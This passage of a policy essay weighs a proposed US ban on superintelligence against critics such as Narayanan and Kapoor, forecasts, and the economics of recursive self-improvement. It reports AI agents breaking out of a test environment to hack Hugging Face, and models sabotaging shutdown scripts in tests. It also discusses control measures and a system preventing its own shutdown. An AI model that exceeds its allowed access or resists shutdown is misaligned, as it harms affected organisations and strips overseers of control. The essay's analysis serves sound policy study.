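Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint pause with China would last only a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. A purely American ban would therefore delay superintelligence only briefly and might mainly change who built it, which would matter little if a badly aligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

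The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American ban could take effect before either was in place. Sanders cites the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as evidence that rivals can cooperate on such a danger. The treaty is encouraging about diplomacy but less so about verification, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a training run looks much like any other data-centre work from the outside. The United States also negotiated the treaty before destroying its missiles, rather than acting first as it would under the bill.

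A ban would be easier to defend if Congress authorised it now but had it begin only when China accepted equivalent limits and inspections. However, the United States would no longer set a moral example by acting first, and each government might wait for the other. Scher and colleagues prefer to start with confidence-building measures such as information-sharing, and to add restrictions in stages. Arms control has historically proceeded this way, but the approach is slow compared with the pace of AI progress that makes them want a ban.

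### Whether the lost benefits are too large

A successful ban would also prevent whatever good a safe superintelligence might do. Suppose it would prevent a fraction f of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that a ban delays it by T years. To save as many lives as it costs, the ban has to lower the probability that all eight billion people die by at least

(f × 60 million × T) / 8 billion

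If f is one half and T is 20 years, this is 7.5 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a 20-year ban would have to remove three-quarters of that risk. A ban lasting more than about 27 years would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed all of the risk. On these assumptions, a permanent ban is much harder to justify than one that ends when superintelligence becomes safe.

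These numbers are invented, and supporters of a ban would dispute two of the assumptions. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Including them could justify a very long delay. The calculation also assumes that only a superintelligence could prevent those deaths. Anthony Aguirre and other signatories of the Statement expect specialised tools to provide much of the benefit in medicine and science. If they are right and superintelligence would prevent only an additional tenth of deaths instead of half, a 20-year ban has to reduce the risk by only 1.5 percentage points to break even.

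That reply is plausible for problems such as predicting the shape of a protein, where a specialised system already works well. It is less convincing for discoveries that combine several fields, and some of the best recent results in mathematics have come from general models. A ban would also have to exempt specialised tools. Scher and colleagues promise such exceptions, but the Sanders–Casar bill defines advanced AI by computing power, so the pause could cover a very large model built only for medicine.

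## AI as Normal Technology: the case against rules built on superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who objected in 2024 to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, do not accept the premise, shared by both sides of the argument over a ban, that superintelligence is something to legislate about. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect AI to take decades to have its full effect and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws. They argue that laws written for a superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense.

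### Why a capable model may change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and use of AI into stages that happen at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption and diffusion come last, as people decide to use the products and reorganize their work around them.

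The last stage is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it isn't safe to let them learn by crashing. People may also spend little time using even popular products. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

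*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Its more important point is that AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for hospital boards or slow customers. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence about jobs and economic growth but much weaker evidence about step 1 of the argument from superintelligence, which could happen inside a few laboratories.

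In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when a company develops it. The Hugging Face breach is a counterexample, because the agents were in a test and one of the models had not been released. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better security would have stopped the agents. That reply is reasonable, but it means a law based on their view would have to cover experiments inside companies as well as products on sale.

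### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence has no single scale on which to place a mouse, a person and a machine, and that it is the wrong thing to measure anyway, because power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters to society. A mediocre general with an army has far more power than a chess program that beats every grandmaster. On this view, the law should limit what people connect a system to and allow it to do, rather than how intelligent it is.

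The AI Futures Project answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that intelligence has several dimensions with a 2017 parody that "proves" no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't help a court, which would have to decide the borderline cases. The objection is therefore more useful against a statute that bans superintelligence by name than against the possibility of building it.

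The distinction between capability and power also fails when a system can use its capability to gain power, because a limit on power holds only if the system is not capable enough to get around it. OpenAI gave its agents access to a test environment, and they were skilled enough at hacking to get into Hugging Face's systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far outperform people at many important tasks. Elections, unlike chess, depend partly on chance, and they think trained teams of forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. It points out that the same reasoning in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, whom amateur "superforecasters" later beat. Neither side can prove its case, but the dispute matters less for control than it may seem, because a system could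 break into a data centre without being able to predict elections.

### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They developed the contrast in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the economy but considers AI's risks abnormal.

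"AI as Normal Technology" calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. The first two features describe most of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, although that bill is going through Congress in the ordinary way. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June had at least the third, since officials used a power meant for something else.

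Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation was expensive but somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They say AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the core techniques are public and rivals match the best models within months. MIRI's researchers would point to advanced chips as a bottleneck, but their own plan also has to restrict research, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that the restrictions would have to keep growing.

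Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience is software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software unusual inputs to expose its faults, have been far better than people at finding those faults for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers benefited, but defenders could test their own systems more thoroughly and gained more. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

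The July breach gives this argument some support. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help fend off the attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*. A law that limited capable models to a few licensed companies might have left Hugging Face worse off.

Supporters of resilience also admit that it has a political weakness. It needs money and cooperation from many agencies, which American governments have been slow to provide, whereas a president can quickly restrict a handful of companies. A more basic problem is that societies become resilient by surviving attacks and learning from them, which a superintelligence might not allow if step 3 of the argument is right. Narayanan and Kapoor do not answer this directly because they reject the sudden jump in capability that would make it likely.

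### Design duties that Narayanan and Kapoor would keep

Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as a premise but still support design requirements. They want people to control AI through methods such as auditing, real-time monitoring and least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Most of these methods apply to the system around a model. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less interested in requirements on the model itself, and they compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

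*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by proponents of the normal-technology view and their main opponents. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want control methods that work even on misaligned systems, and they oppose giving any current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also think developers should have to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors should examine models during and after training. A law containing all these measures would be stricter than any AI law Congress has passed.

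Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how long such measures would work. The Project compares the measures to ordinary cybersecurity, which is adequate against criminals but not against a determined foreign intelligence service. An intelligence agency also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, and the Project thinks a superintelligence would make alignment necessary for the same reason. The duties Narayanan and Kapoor propose could therefore be enough for today's agents even if they became inadequate later.

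Narayanan posted his main restatement of the theory, *What will be left for us to work on?*, on 13 July 2026, three days before the Hugging Face attack was disclosed. Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. This is more cautious than his earlier comment, quoted by O'Reilly, that self-improvement would be no exception to the historical pattern.

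In August, he and Kapoor published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which draws on two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. In early September, the selection of their most important essays in *At a glance* included nothing specifically about the breaches.

### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

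Another group of critics thinks that talk of superintelligence helps the companies that are causing harm now. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probability without understanding them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored real ones, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted companies to document their training data and make clear when people were looking at synthetic media.

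The Wire Science suggests that AI companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them much less than repairing the harm they already do. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The charge of self-interest is weaker against companies that accept costly limits, and weaker still against campaigners who want to close those companies down.

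The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present problems. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and preregistered them, committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

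The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every condition people cared more about the immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But participants can say they are very concerned about every risk on a list, whereas a committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines rather than the effect of years of coverage, and they did not measure effects on research funding or journalists' choice of stories.

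The European Code made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination but kept it compulsory to assess the risk of loss of control. The drafters had a legal reason, so this choice does not prove that they were distracted, but it shows why a survey of the public cannot settle the matter.

Campaigners may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organizations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They report that messages about employment, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Campaigners for a law against superintelligence might therefore win more support by talking about these subjects, but voters who backed a bill to protect jobs might not defend its rules on AI self-improvement.

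A better reply to the distraction objection is that many duties address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. A requirement to document training data, for example, helps auditors look for bias and helps safety researchers trace the source of a dangerous trait. The objection still applies to rules that serve only one of these purposes, because they compete for time.

### Whether self-improvement would run away

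The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is far too weak for so large a claim. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process. An AI that wrote code a thousand times faster would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips.

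Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this dispute into something researchers can measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Greater efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable models, which can help with the research. Progress accelerates without additional researchers or chips if

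a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the discovery of improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is then 0.8, so each advance helps the next one too little and growth slows. If models become better researchers and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion would not happen if a were low enough, or if b fell because research still needed scarce human judgement or computing power for experiments.

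Cunningham and colleagues then calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4-fold at 9% per point, compared with about fourfold at 15%. They stress that the data are poor and that the gain per point seems to be rising, so they cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

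Anthropic's own finding that its pace of progress has not doubled in a sustained way supports the same conclusion, but doubling is a different test from the 15% threshold, which concerns whether acceleration feeds itself. A company could double its speed once with better tools and then continue at that speed. It could also pass the threshold before its pace had doubled. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help is therefore compatible with both results, though it makes them less reassuring.

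*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research process, including training, testing and deployment, and treats the delay before an improvement speeds up later research as a separate quantity. A long delay would give people more time to notice a strong feedback loop. Amodei's proposed waiting period would lengthen that delay.

Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to treat an intelligence explosion as certain, but the argument from superintelligence can hold without one. Step 1 requires AI to pass the human level eventually, which steady progress could achieve. The AI Futures Project adds that growth can be continuous and still too fast to handle, and compares it to skiing down Everest. If progress is slow, however, step 3 is much weaker, because developers would have longer to find and repair faults.

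Cunningham and colleagues also list figures that companies could publish, such as the share of technical advances that come from AI and how they divide their research budgets. A law requiring companies to publish these figures would cost very little and would help settle the dispute. Either side would find it hard to oppose, because Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents already agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

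### Forecasts that differ by decades

According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", and Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had perhaps a year to act. Most forecasters expect superintelligence to take longer, and they disagree widely about how long.

The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint statement gave median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything top humans can do at a computer, but faster and more cheaply. Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

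| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Thomas Larsen | Strong AGI | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | Strong AGI | 2035 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
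| Narayanan and Kapoor | People still better than AI at many jobs | At least until about 2075 |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. In the institute's survey, AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than the one in the first row. None of the rows is a forecast of superintelligence, which could come soon after AGI or much later. The institute says recent results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

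Someone can expect AGI early without thinking the danger is high. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview about the Hugging Face breach, Mounk quotes him as putting extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing.

More evidence may not narrow the disagreement soon. In the joint statement, both sides agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. The leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, and failures at tasks like booking a flight would not refute their opponents.

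Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing this uncertainty. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or 100%, and further observation showed that the asteroid would miss. The comparison shows why research is valuable, but astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could count on better measurements years before it. Nobody knows whether evidence about a superintelligence would come that early.

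The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty does not justify acting as if the danger were zero. It notes that in early March 2020, people could still dismiss a pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. This is fair, but a legislature cannot use it to decide how much to spend.

The spread in forecasts matters more when a rule is expensive. Suppose a working off switch costs the industry $100 million a year and a pause costs $500 billion a year. If each rule takes effect 20 years too early, the switch wastes $2 billion and the pause wastes $10 trillion. Legislators can therefore require the switch without knowing whose forecast is right, but they need much more confidence in an early date to justify the pause.

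Legislators can also write laws that depend on capability instead of dates. If a duty begins when a model can do most of the work of AI research, a legislator who expects that in 2028 and one who expects it in 2060 can vote for the same text. A reliable test is hard to find, though, and perplexity alone is not good enough. This method also does not work for an immediate ban, which has to rely on a forecast.

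### Rules justified by incidents and present harms

A compromise could base requirements only on present harms and actual incidents, without appealing to superintelligence. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which, according to the legal review site Jotwell, does not count against laws on harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Since July 2026 the compromise would allow much more than before, because the breaches provide a reason for rules on agents that leave their test environments. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) writes that the attack should make every company reconsider how it secures its agents.

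The requirements in the earlier cases divide roughly as follows:

| Case | Survives on incidents and present harms | Needs superintelligence or runaway self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically Aligned Design | Secure test environments, review boards, tools for understanding a system's reasoning | Choosing a method today because a superintelligence built another way could not be corrected |
| Off-switch bills | Shutting down every copy a company controls, including in training, and reporting incidents | A switch that still works when a far more capable system tries to defeat it |
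| European Code | Sandboxes, outside evaluation, reports of serious breaches | Safety margins for abilities that no model has shown |
| Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI | A separate check on an agent's important actions, verified DNA synthesis machines | Proofs for all code on powerful chips, or a rule against general agents |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals | Minimum monitorability, safety documentation, embedded evaluators | A limit on well-aligned AI, and most of the waiting period |
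| Proposed bans | Inspections and the power to disconnect a dangerous model | A ban on superintelligence, low limits on training, restrictions on research |

A few requirements are hard to classify because current evidence supports only part of them. Current models have sabotaged shutdown scripts in laboratory tests, which justifies testing a shutdown switch against a model that resists, but not requiring the switch to withstand a superintelligence. The breaches would justify a short wait before a company uses a new model for research, which could give security testers time to examine it. Extending the wait to slow the whole cycle of improvement requires a forecast about where the cycle leads.

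The compromise would be easier to defend in court than a ban on superintelligence. A company challenging a sandbox rule would have to account for several real break-ins, while one challenging the ban could call witnesses who think the danger is imaginary. The sandbox rule would still be justified if AI progress stopped. The compromise would also restore duties that the debate about superintelligence tends to neglect, such as labelling synthetic media and checking hiring software for discrimination.

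Its main weakness is that the law would change only after an incident. This is tolerable when early failures are small and resemble the later, larger ones, as they often do in aviation. People could learn from the breaches of 2026 because the companies could still stop their agents afterwards. But if a system prevented its own shutdown, that incident might be the last one anyone could learn from. A legislature that required such an incident before acting would therefore be rejecting step 3 of the argument without examining it.

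A less rigid version would count laboratory results and near misses as evidence, along with real harm. A legislature could then require drills in shutting down models that resist, even though no such model has yet hurt anyone. This version would still not support a permanent ban, because experiments on today's models cannot show that every future design will be unsafe.
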